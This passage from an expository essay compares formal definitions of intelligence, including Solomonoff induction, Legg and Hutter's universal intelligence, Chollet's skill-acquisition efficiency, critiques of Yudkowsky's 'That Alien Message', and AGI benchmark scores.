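No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, however long it runs, whereas the deductive puzzles in the previous section were solvable but took too long. Some programs run forever without printing the next symbol, and no procedure can identify all of them. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, so its estimate of M(x) rises towards the true value, but there is no general way to calculate how close the estimate is.

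A trained network can approximate the method. A network that learns to predict sequences from many sources does best by matching a mixture of those sources, weighted by how often each appears in training. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, analyse a predictor that falls short of the ideal mixture by η bits in total. The extra prediction error is at most proportional to η when averaged over all sources, but for a single source with description length K it can be proportional to η × 2ᴷ, where 2ᴷ is about a billion at K = 30.

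The reason is that a predictor can fail badly after an opening that almost never occurs while its average score barely changes. If a source always begins with that opening, the predictor will fail every time. This is a worst case, and a real network may spread its errors more evenly. Li and Teng think this effect helps explain why language models can have strong average scores and still do poorly in rare environments. We therefore can't use the figure of 347 to guarantee how a language model would handle an unfamiliar 1,000-bit law.

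### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, uses the same weights. In their framework an agent takes actions, and an environment responds with observations and rewards. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer can simulate and that never gives a total reward above 1. K(μ) is the environment's description length, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it. An environment with a 10-bit description has 32 times the weight of one with a 15-bit description.

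Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. It chooses the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The learner would play terrible chess, but it gains something in almost every environment, while Deep Blue gains only in chess, which has a small weight. The simple learner therefore has the higher universal intelligence. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an uncomputable theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff induction with perfect planning.

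An agent's universal intelligence score includes the benefit of any built-in knowledge. In an environment that offers a total reward of 1, an agent that starts with the right strategy collects the full reward, while one that has to work the strategy out might lose 0.3 first. The first agent scores higher there, even if its designer wrote the strategy in. Knowledge of a single environment adds little to the total score, but knowledge that helps in many simple environments could add a lot. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that Legg and Hutter even suggested letting agents train on sample environments before the test.

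The measure favors fast learning, because an agent loses reward while it explores, but it doesn't account for how much computation the agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that we wouldn't consider a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. That fits the everyday meaning of "intelligent", but leaving out computation means that the measure can't distinguish an agent that works out its actions from one that looks them up in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept this and say that only performance matters.

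Universal intelligence depends on the choice of machine even more than Solomonoff induction does. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* considers a machine that already includes three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Such a machine would give realistic environments more weight, so an agent with built-in knowledge of our world would score higher. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. But Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unlucky choice of machine can make even AIXI behave very badly, and they concluded that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

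### That Alien Message

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is a well-known argument that very little data could be enough. In the story, the average person is as clever as someone with an IQ of 140 today. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, and after a month and a half they have transmitted 4,194,304 bits, forming a grid of 512 by 256 cells. Some researchers think the grid shows objects in five-dimensional space, and others think it encodes a cellular automaton. To test such theories, the researchers show students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

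A second grid arrives ten years later. It is consistent with small movements of the five-dimensional objects but with none of the leading automata, so physicists start working out laws of motion. The third grid forces a major revision, the fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and to be running our universe as a simulation. Humanity learns their psychology and escapes into their world in what seems to the senders like three days.

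Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

His argument starts from the premise that the laws of our universe are not very complicated in absolute terms, and that much of the mathematics needed to describe them can be invented without observations. Bernhard Riemann developed his geometry before Einstein used it. Mathematicians who had never seen an accelerating ball would still have invented calculus, for example to solve optimization problems.

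Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data limits what can be inferred. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit gives no information about anything it isn't correlated with. But he considers this limit far higher than people assume. A reasoner with infinite computing power could simulate every simple universe and see which ones contain an Earth where the stars flicker in the observed order. The flickers would then give information about any feature of those universes that correlates with them, even slightly.

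Singling out a law with a prior probability of 2 to the minus 1,000 takes about 1,000 bits of evidence. One uncompressed webcam frame of an apple, at 640 by 480 pixels, has over seven million bits, but nearly all of them could be about the apple's skin rather than the law.

### What the frames contain

In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist, examined the claim in detail. He took it to mean that a superintelligence would judge Newton's law of gravity very likely after seeing three frames, and general relativity fairly likely after seeing one frame of an apple and one of some grass. He admitted that the claim could instead mean the superintelligence would merely invent the equations, but objected that a monkey with a typewriter could do that too.

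titotal agrees that the first few images would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further than points near its edge, while some marks disappear on one side and new ones appear on the other. This suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame makes it possible to see that the speed changes. After that, each frame adds less, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains no more useful information than a very cheap one.

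Newton's law states that all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two apples falling side by side is too small to see. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple by about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds (titotal's figure for the acceleration is ten times too small, but his argument still holds). A gentle breeze pushes an apple with billions of times as much force. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out air currents.

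The frames also fit laws simpler than Newton's. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, objects might naturally accelerate downwards, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall with Newton's law, the superintelligence would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture. It also couldn't tell whether gravity weakens with the square of the distance, with the cube, or not at all. General relativity would be even harder to infer, because its classic tests used Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun.

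The grass doesn't help, because how it bends depends on its density, mass and internal structure, and the picture shows none of these. titotal also reveals that both of his example images came from computer graphics. The software contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so any reasoner that inferred either from the images would have been wrong about how they were made.

### Replies to the investigation

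One commenter objected that titotal had treated the superintelligence like a clever human with a physics problem, and argued for thinking of it as something close to AIXI instead. He reasoned that general relativity or quantum field theory probably takes less than a kilobyte of code, while a few images contain a couple of megabytes, which should be more than enough to infer either theory.

Another commenter answered that the law is only a small part of the hypothesis. A program has to reproduce the pixels, so it also needs rules that link the physics to the camera's output. These rules must specify that there is a camera, where it points, the size of the planet it is on, and that the planet has apples, which makes them much more complex than the laws. Since Solomonoff induction counts every bit of the program equally, it may prefer a more complicated law with simpler linking rules. The first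 commenter replied that the rules might still fit into a few megabytes, and guessed that a gigabyte of varied video could be enough. Nobody in the exchange calculated any of these lengths.

A commenter also disputed whether Newton's law should be the default, pointing out that the equations of general relativity are short when written in the right mathematics, and that Newton's theory seems simpler partly because we learn it first. Newtonian gravity is easier to simulate, but Solomonoff induction ignores running time. titotal conceded that general relativity might be the simplest theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism, but a reasoner with three frames doesn't know those laws. The commenter declined to defend the claim about three frames.

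Others thought the light in the picture might be more informative than the fall, because reflections and colours could lead to electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. titotal replied that a webcam records only three brightness values per pixel, through filters whose frequencies the reasoner doesn't know, and that three values aren't enough to determine a spectrum.

### Considering a theory and having grounds for it

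Yudkowsky's premises mostly hold. The laws of physics could probably be written as a short program on any ordinary machine, and a reasoner can invent mathematics without data. His limit on what a bit can reveal is also correct, but it is an upper limit. Its third part, that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with, counts against the apple example, because only the parts of the video that general relativity and its rivals predict differently can help to choose between them.

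Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let G be general relativity, C a rule that things fall with constant acceleration, and D the video. Then

P(G | D) / P(C | D) = P(G) / P(C) × P(D | G) / P(D | C)

The last fraction compares how well the two laws predict the video. An apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres in three frames at 30 frames per second. The relativistic correction is about a billionth of that, which is less than the width of an atom, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. Both laws therefore predict the same pixels, so the fraction is 1 and the video doesn't change their relative probabilities. If general relativity takes 100 more bits to describe, it is about 10³⁰ times less probable than constant acceleration both before and after the video.

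Three frames can't test whether the apple's acceleration is constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three heights exactly. A test needs a fourth frame. This also makes the weaker version of the claim doubtful. According to *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky's team of physicists and cryptographers could deduce principles on the order of Galilean gravity from one or two frames. Without motion blur or some other clue to the apple's speed, two frames show only that it has moved. Any such principle would also be inferred by induction, not strictly deduced.

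In one sense, Yudkowsky's claim is true of the ideal reasoner. Solomonoff induction includes every computable hypothesis from the start, so a computable version of general relativity is in the mixture before the first frame, and its inclusion doesn't depend on the apple. A physically possible superintelligence would be able to consider only some hypotheses, but might well include general relativity because its mathematics is elegant. Including it would show inventiveness and would be useful later if better data arrived, but it wouldn't yet be a reason to rely on the theory.

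The best reply on Yudkowsky's behalf is that constant acceleration explains only the fall, while a full physical theory might also explain the light, the apple and the existence of someone with a camera. A program that simulates a whole universe and then finds this camera in it could be shorter than one that describes each thing in the picture separately. For three frames, the separate description is probably shorter, because finding the camera within a universe also takes many bits, but for years of varied video the universe program might be shorter. How much video that would take depends on the machine chosen to run the programs and on program lengths that nobody knows how to compute.

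The physicists in the story come to the first grid with their civilisation's mathematics and experience of a physical world, which the webcam's owner may lack, so their success doesn't show what a mind could do with the grids alone. A similar problem arose when some readers cited a Cornell program that had found conserved quantities in the motion of pendulums. A critic pointed out that the team had already reduced the scene to positions and velocities, chosen heavy parts so that air resistance hardly mattered, and told the program to look for conserved quantities. Yudkowsky agreed that the result didn't support his claim.

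A reasoner that settled on constant acceleration after three frames would have drawn the conclusion the evidence supported, even though it is wrong about the universe. Legg and Hutter describe a similar case. A questioner points to twenty $10 notes one at a time and hands over each one if the player says yes. After 12 rounds, saying yes again is the intelligent choice, even if the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13 and a player who failed to notice the pattern might survive by luck.

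Different observations can remove this kind of error, but more intelligence can't. titotal emphasises that physicists found the laws of nature by isolating one variable at a time, often with equipment built for the purpose. A superintelligence that could choose its own experiments might therefore need far less data than one that only watches apples. Attempts to have language models rediscover relativity avoid the problem by starting from old physics texts, which already report the results of many experiments.

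## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Solomonoff induction starts from data and gives the predictions an ideal reasoner would make. One can also start from a skill and ask how much information a learner needs to acquire it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) builds on this question and defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks went beyond that experience.

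Chollet's reason is that we can't infer much from skill alone about how it was acquired. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, probably using abilities that are useful for other things too. But a chess program may owe its strength to rules its programmers wrote or to millions of practice games. Chollet argues that with unlimited rules or unlimited data, developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like without making it any better at handling unfamiliar situations.

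### The formula

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the skill program it generates, which is a fixed procedure for handling one task. In machine learning, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. His definition of intelligence therefore applies to AlphaZero's training method, not to the network that plays chess.

Training runs in a loop. The task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and the task returns a score and some feedback. The system then updates itself and generates a new skill program. Chollet calls the whole sequence a curriculum. When it ends, the last skill program faces new situations without the system's help, and its average total score there is its skill. The intelligence of the system is

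I = Avg [ ω × θ × Σ P_C × GD / (P + E) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Avg | The average over all tasks in the scope, which is the range of tasks the comparison covers |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| ω | How much the examiner values that level of skill at that task |
| Σ | The sum over every curriculum C that brings the system to θ |
| P_C | The probability of curriculum C |
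| GD | Generalisation difficulty: how far the test goes beyond the training |
| P | Priors: how much of the solution the system has at the start |
| E | Experience: how much relevant new information the system receives |

The last three use description length, which Chollet writes as H. Let S be the shortest program that reaches skill θ, R the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and L₀ the system before training. H(S | L₀) is the length of the shortest program that produces S with L₀ as an extra input. Then

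P = [H(S) − H(S | L₀)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | R, L₀) / H(S)

E = Σ [H(S | Lₜ) − H(S | Lₜ, dₜ)] / H(S)

where Lₜ is the system at step t, dₜ is the data it receives at that step, and the sum covers all steps.

P counts only relevant knowledge, so knowing French poetry adds almost nothing to a system's priors for chess. E leaves out noise and anything the system has already learned, but it counts a fact three times if a slow learner needs to hear it three times.

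Generalisation difficulty (GD) is less intuitive. It is high when a good solution needs a lot of information that neither the initial system nor the simplest rule fitting the training data can supply. That rule can fail on new data, even though it often seems the best one to keep. In Chollet's example, a learner labelling points on a line has seen that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule, "true if the number is above zero", fails if the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds.

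### A worked case

Suppose the shortest program that plays a new card game well is 1,000 bits long, and Anna, Ben and Clara from the first section all learn to play it equally well. To simplify the calculation, let ω and θ be 1 and let each person have only one possible curriculum.

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of the solution known at the start | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Relevant bits received in training | 900 | 1,000 | 0 |
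| Bits that neither R nor the initial system supplies | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| P + E | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| GD | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Score | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

Ben already knew a similar game, so he had only 500 bits to learn. He retains only half of what he still needs on each pass, so he receives 500 bits, then 250, then 125 and so on, for a total of 1,000. Anna's score is three times his, although they play equally well. Clara scores zero because she knew the whole solution in advance.

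When skill comes from built-in rules, the score falls mainly because GD is lower. If Ben had absorbed everything the first time, his P + E would be 1, the same as Anna's, but he would still score only 0.3 because his earlier knowledge left him less to work out. A learner who ends up with the shortest solution can't bring P + E much below 1 except by lucky guessing, since every bit of that solution has to come from prior knowledge or experience.

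More data can have the same effect. If a teacher showed Anna every situation that could come up in the test, the shortest program for the training situations would also pass the test, so GD and her score would both be 0. The score also depends on reliability. If Anna reached the required skill with only half of the likely curricula, her 0.6 would become 0.3.

The formula gives almost no credit for deduction, because description length does not account for running time. A short program can play perfect chess by trying every continuation, and AlphaZero had the rules and a search procedure from the start. Read literally, the formula makes AlphaZero's P for chess nearly 1 and its GD nearly 0, so it gives almost no credit for nine hours of training. A mathematician who proves a theorem from axioms she already knows would also get almost no credit. To avoid this, the formula would need a limit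 on running time like the one Finzi and colleagues build into epiplexity.

### Core knowledge as a common starting point

No person or machine can learn from data without making assumptions about it, so a fair test has to allow some. Chollet wants to compare machines with people on tasks that matter to people, so he proposes allowing the knowledge that people are born with. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every possible agent on a single absolute scale.

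He distinguishes three kinds of innate prior. Reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, are too specific to the body to matter here. Priors about how to learn, such as the expectation that events have causes, are part of the intelligence that the test is supposed to measure, so an examiner shouldn't equalise them. That leaves knowledge about the world. For this, Chollet relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology with four parts:

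- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

This starting point is short enough to write down, and a developer can build it into a machine. It is also much the same in everyone, because evolution passes on information slowly and only about stable features of the environment. Test tasks should avoid everything that people acquire later, including language, arrows, the concept of a cat, and chess. Chollet's ARC puzzles, which he published with the definition, follow these rules.

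The list is not certain. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) quotes psychologists who think there may be a fifth system, for recognising social partners. Adults have also spent decades looking at objects and shapes, and leaving words out of a test doesn't remove the effect of that practice.

The line between knowledge and learning ability is also not sharp. Chollet admits that the brain's machinery for spatial navigation could count as either. His formula doesn't separate the two, since L₀ includes both the system's learning procedure and its stored knowledge. If the procedure suits the task, P rises, even though Chollet says that priors about how to learn are intelligence itself.

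### Definitions with a similar idea

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when a system has no perfect procedure for a problem, and resources are insufficient when it lacks the time or computing capacity to run one. An intelligent system must therefore have finite capacity, respond in real time, and accept tasks it was never prepared for. A sorting program, however useful, has no intelligence under this definition because its ability never changes. Wang treats adaptation as an attempt that can fail, so a system that sensibly adjusts to past experience is adapting even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse.

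Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He measures a system's optimisation power by how rare outcomes as good as the one it brings about are among all possible outcomes. If only one in 1,024 is as good, that is 10 bits. Efficiency takes into account the resources the system uses. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains that natural selection would otherwise look as intelligent as human engineers, who could do far better if they also had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. If resources are ignored, his definition is close to Legg and Hutter's. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, calls Legg and Hutter's definition the "optimization power" concept.

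A commenter called Toby objected that a rare result isn't necessarily hard to produce. Only two strings of 10 million bits are all zeros or all ones, so producing one takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation, although a few lines of code can do it. Many more strings encode a pleasant song as an MP3 file, so producing one takes fewer bits of optimisation, but composing the song is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy only because people see the short program at once. He said it would be the harder of the two for a mind that made random attempts and learned only whether each had succeeded. This is a fair answer about random search, but it also means that the number of bits doesn't measure how much thought a solution took.

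Michael Timothy Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence is the ability to generalise from little information, and proposes a way to achieve it. He chooses the weakest hypothesis that fits the data, meaning the least specific, whereas Solomonoff induction favours the shortest. For example, someone who has watched three games of chess could memorise each as a rule that applies only to that game, or infer rules that apply to every game. The general rules are weaker and cover more tasks, but they must still give the right answers in the games already seen, which excludes a rule that allows any move.

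Bennett presents a proof that choosing the weakest adequate rules maximises intelligence in his framework, and experiments in which this choice did substantially better than choosing the shortest description. Unlike description length, weakness is computable if a finite set of small programs can describe the task, though he concedes that the computation can be very large. The number of tasks a rule covers depends on the set of programs used to describe them, so the measure he calls objective could still depend partly on the choice of machine, which he wanted to avoid.

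*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines intelligence as doing "more with less", or explaining more and more with a modest set of basic ideas. The inverse-square law, for example, covers gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator has many efficient procedures but can't draw analogies between them or adapt one into another. A good mathematician can do both, despite often being poor at calculation. Krakauer and colleagues judged that language models showed capability at best and that their intelligence was unproven. Under their definition, someone would have to show that a model uses compact general concepts internally to solve many kinds of problem to overturn this judgement, because better answers alone wouldn't be enough.

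Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, gives this contrast a formula. The intelligence density of a system is

log₂ N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to predict the other. Choi compares two ways of multiplying. A table of all products up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is 13.3 / 70,000, or about 0.0002 (Choi's figure is lower, apparently by mistake). The method taught in school needs only the small multiplication table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all. For numbers with n digits its density is about 6.6n / 800, which is 0.8 at 100 digits and continues to rise.

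Choi says a system "knows" a subject if its density grows without limit as the problems get larger, and "memorizes" if its description has to grow with the number of answers. He puts both language models and human brains among the systems that know. But he doesn't consider how a system acquired its rules. A network that discovered long multiplication from one page has the same density as an identical network that needed a billion pages, while Chollet's formula could give them very different scores. Density also doesn't depend on whether the outputs are correct.

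| Definition | What it holds fixed or counts as a cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Priors and experience, in bits | Computation |
| Wang | A shortage of knowledge and resources | A numerical score |
| Yudkowsky | Resources of every kind | A way of adding them up |
| Michael Bennett | The examples the learner has seen | The work of finding the weakest rules |
| Krakauer and colleagues | The number of basic ideas | A formula |
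| Choi | The length of the system's description | How the system learned |

### Nobody can compute the score

Gurevich finds Chollet's mathematics unconvincing. Description length depends on the programming language, and he shows that changing the language can move generalisation difficulty (GD) from near 0 to near 1. Suppose that in one language GD's numerator is 1 bit and its denominator is 100 bits, so GD is 1/100. In a language where every description is a million bits longer, GD is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1.

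The change can also alter a ranking. In the card game, the extra million bits cancel out in P and E, which depend on differences between description lengths, but not in the numerator of GD. Anna's score becomes 1,000,600 / 1,000, or about 1,001. Ben's becomes 667 and Clara's 1,000. Clara, who learned nothing, now scores higher than Ben and almost as high as Anna.

The student in the dialogue suggests agreeing on one language with as little built-in information as possible. No sensible language would waste a million bits, but even a difference of 2,000 bits would matter for a card game that takes 1,000 bits to describe. Gurevich answers that description length is uncomputable in any language, and that no computable method can estimate it to within a fixed number of bits for all strings.

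Chollet doesn't expect anyone to calculate the exact score. He suggests researchers could aim at a computable approximation, and in practice he recommends a simpler comparison. The examiner chooses tasks that both systems can learn, makes sure the systems have similar priors, sets a level of skill, and sees which system reaches it with less experience. Gurevich thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on the mathematics, which can still serve as inspiration. That seems right, but it means that researchers can't use the formula to decide which of two real systems is more intelligent.

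### Priors are hard to measure

The simpler comparison still requires similar priors. In principle, the formula can compare systems that start with different knowledge, but Chollet calls measuring that knowledge "generally impractical". He also says a test based on core knowledge isn't suitable for AI systems with more extensive priors, which, taken strictly, would exclude every large language model.

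A better solution is to choose tasks for which the extra knowledge is useless. P counts only information about the task at hand, so a system that has read every encyclopedia and a child who has read none can have nearly equal priors for a puzzle that is new to both. The examiner then has to show that the puzzle is new to the system, rather than measure everything the system knows. This is hard when nobody can say exactly what the system has learned or which parts might help.

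### Samples, time or money

Efficiency also depends on which resource is counted. Chollet counts information because he thought it the most useful measure for AI research at the time, but he lists computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives. He notes that information often correlates with energy and risk.

Two learners can rank differently on data than on computation, as in the first section's exam example. Converting both into money gives a single ranking, but that ranking can change with prices even when the learners stay the same. Suppose one robot learns to stack crates in 20 attempts with 1,000 hours of computing, and another in 200 attempts with 10 hours. If an attempt costs $100 and an hour of computing $1, training costs $3,000 for the first robot and $20,010 for the second. If an attempt costs $1 and an hour of computing $10, training costs $10,020 for the first and $300 for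 the second.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a related objection to Yudkowsky. He argued that dividing by resources makes little sense and that one should instead describe how a system's output varies with each input. Yudkowsky conceded that his division was "handwaving". If one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratio is the same, but the second may be much better designed. Yudkowsky also didn't want to rely on market prices, since they only reflect the judgement of whoever sets them. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. That would leave the two robots unranked, which is probably the right result without knowing their purpose.

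Rankings can also change during learning. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares a student who learns fast but slows down at 90 per cent of the material with one who starts slowly but is faster from there on, and asks which is more intelligent, given that most subjects have no end point. Fixing a level of skill, as Chollet does, lets us rank the two students at that level, but the ranking may differ between 80 and 99 per cent. Comparing whole learning curves is therefore better, as with deductive power at different budgets.

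### Fast learners that never get far

A system could learn very efficiently up to a low level of skill and then stop. The formula above gives no credit below the required skill θ, but Chollet's second version replaces θ with the highest skill the system itself can reach. Under that version, a learner that stops at 30 points, with a GD of 0.6 and a P + E of 1, would score 30 × 0.6 / 1 = 18. One that reaches 90 points, with a GD of 0.3 and a P + E of 2, would score 90 × 0.3 / 2 = 13.5. The weight ω can reverse this ranking if the examiner values high skill enough, but then the result depends on the examiner's choice.

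Wang's definition is more vulnerable to this objection because it counts the attempt to adapt, not the outcome. In their reply to him, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin suggest giving task success a slightly larger role, which they think would better fit how people talk about animals and human experts. Requiring a minimum level of skill is a reasonable way to do this, but if the level is too high, only slow learners with a lot of knowledge may reach it.

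### Learning efficiency and the ordinary meaning of "intelligence"

Chen also argues that learning efficiency isn't what people mean by intelligence. Children learn better than adults, he points out, so the definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. It would also rank machines far above people, because machines can memorise hundreds of thousands of items quickly. The objection about machines doesn't really apply to Chollet, who measures efficiency by the information a learner uses, not the time it takes, and gives no credit for memorising items that the test repeats. Chen also says that Chollet assumes unlimited data and computing power, but Chollet warns that skill is uninformative about intelligence when data is unlimited.

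The objection about children is stronger. A defender could say that the objection holds only for some kinds of learning, or that adults really do lose some fluid ability while their knowledge grows. But the defender would then be using "intelligence" for only part of what the word usually covers. Chen instead proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from the predictions. Someone who foresees rain and takes an umbrella therefore counts as more intelligent than someone who foresees it and gets wet. Unlike Chollet's definition, this one doesn't correct for what the predictor already knew.

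Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, and Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. Fluid ability is the obvious candidate. Chollet offers his definition as a useful goal for research and doesn't claim that it is the "one true" definition. Gurevich finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence, but doubts that such a broad notion comes down to learning efficiency. Most patients would call a doctor intelligent if she diagnosed rare diseases well, even if she had needed twice as long as her classmates to learn how.

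## Whether accumulated knowledge counts as intelligence

A definition of intelligence can exclude a doctor's knowledge from the comparison by giving everyone the same starting point, count it against her, or count it as part of her intelligence.

Suppose a senior doctor and a junior one, who has read half as much, both correctly diagnose the same rare disease. An examiner who wants them to start with equal knowledge learns nothing from this, and would have to give both an unfamiliar problem and the same notes. If knowledge counts against the score, as in Chollet's formula, the junior doctor ranks higher because she did as well with less. If knowledge is part of intelligence, the senior doctor ranks higher because she could also diagnose many diseases her colleague has never heard of. Patients choosing a doctor would want the ranking that credits knowledge, while a medical school choosing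 students might prefer the one that rewards doing as well with less.

### A definition that includes knowledge

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count knowledge as part of intelligence. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, each weighted at 10 per cent. The theory grew out of the work on fluid and crystallised ability and now underlies most professional intelligence tests.

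| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, other people's beliefs, planning, adaptation | 0 | 7 |
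| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
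| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Strict deduction is worth only two of the hundred points, induction four, and "adaptation" one. In the adaptation test, the test-taker has to infer an unstated sorting rule after being told only whether each attempt was right. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. These scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, not late 2026, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect scores to vary somewhat between graders.

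*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) separates reasoning from knowledge by classing reasoning, working memory and speed as fluid abilities, and knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and both kinds of long-term memory as crystallised ones. It leaves out vision and hearing. With the scores grouped this way, GPT-4 has 44 per cent of the crystallised points and 17 per cent of the fluid ones, and GPT-5 has 66 and 47 per cent. The gap therefore narrowed from 27 percentage points to 19.

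But long-term memory storage is the ability to learn new things, which many people would consider closer to fluid ability. If we count it as fluid, GPT-5 has about 83 per cent of the crystallised points and 35 per cent of the fluid ones, and the gap between the two has grown since GPT-4. So whether GPT-5 looks more or less reliant on knowledge than GPT-4 depends on how we classify this one ability, which is debatable.

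Adding up the domain scores can also obscure a serious gap. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage. It would earn nine points towards AGI from those two domains, although it couldn't retain anything from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that an average lets exceptional strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede the point and recommend publishing the full profile of domain scores with the total.

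They also describe how a model's strengths hide its weaknesses. A long context window lets a model work with material it has no way to remember, and a search engine makes up for unreliable recall. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that these create a brittle illusion of generality.

### The exchange-rate argument

In online discussions of AI progress, some people argue that knowledge as a whole works like this in language models:

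1. Performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge.
2. Within some range, more knowledge can make up for less intelligence, at some exchange rate.
3. Language models have far more knowledge than any person.
4. Therefore their performance makes them look more intelligent than they are.

The argument came up in a dispute over Yudkowsky's claim that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds. Yudkowsky has since accepted that AI systems took longer to cross that gap than he expected. A defender of the claim suggested that the gap is small, but that developers have been crossing it mainly by adding knowledge, which raises performance more slowly than adding intelligence would.

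Suppose performance depends on intelligence I and relevant knowledge K, and more of either raises it. As a simple example, let performance be I × K. A person with I = 10 and K = 20 performs at 200. A model that also performs at 200 but has K = 100 must have I = 2. These figures are invented, but for any function that rises with both quantities, if a person and a model perform equally well, the one with more knowledge is less intelligent.

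But the conclusion no longer follows if the model performs better than the person. With K = 100 and a performance of 1,500, the model's intelligence would be 15, which is higher than the person's. To decide such cases, we would need to know what the exchange rate is, not just that there is one. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks where models and people are about equally good, and it can't settle anything about tasks where models are far ahead.

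The third premise is well supported for facts that people have written down. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes asking successive models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest run by a student group at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o could identify the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from 2023, and by April 2026 several models could name challenges from multiple years. Few people outside the contest could do that, and the same models can also answer questions about law, medicine and medieval history.

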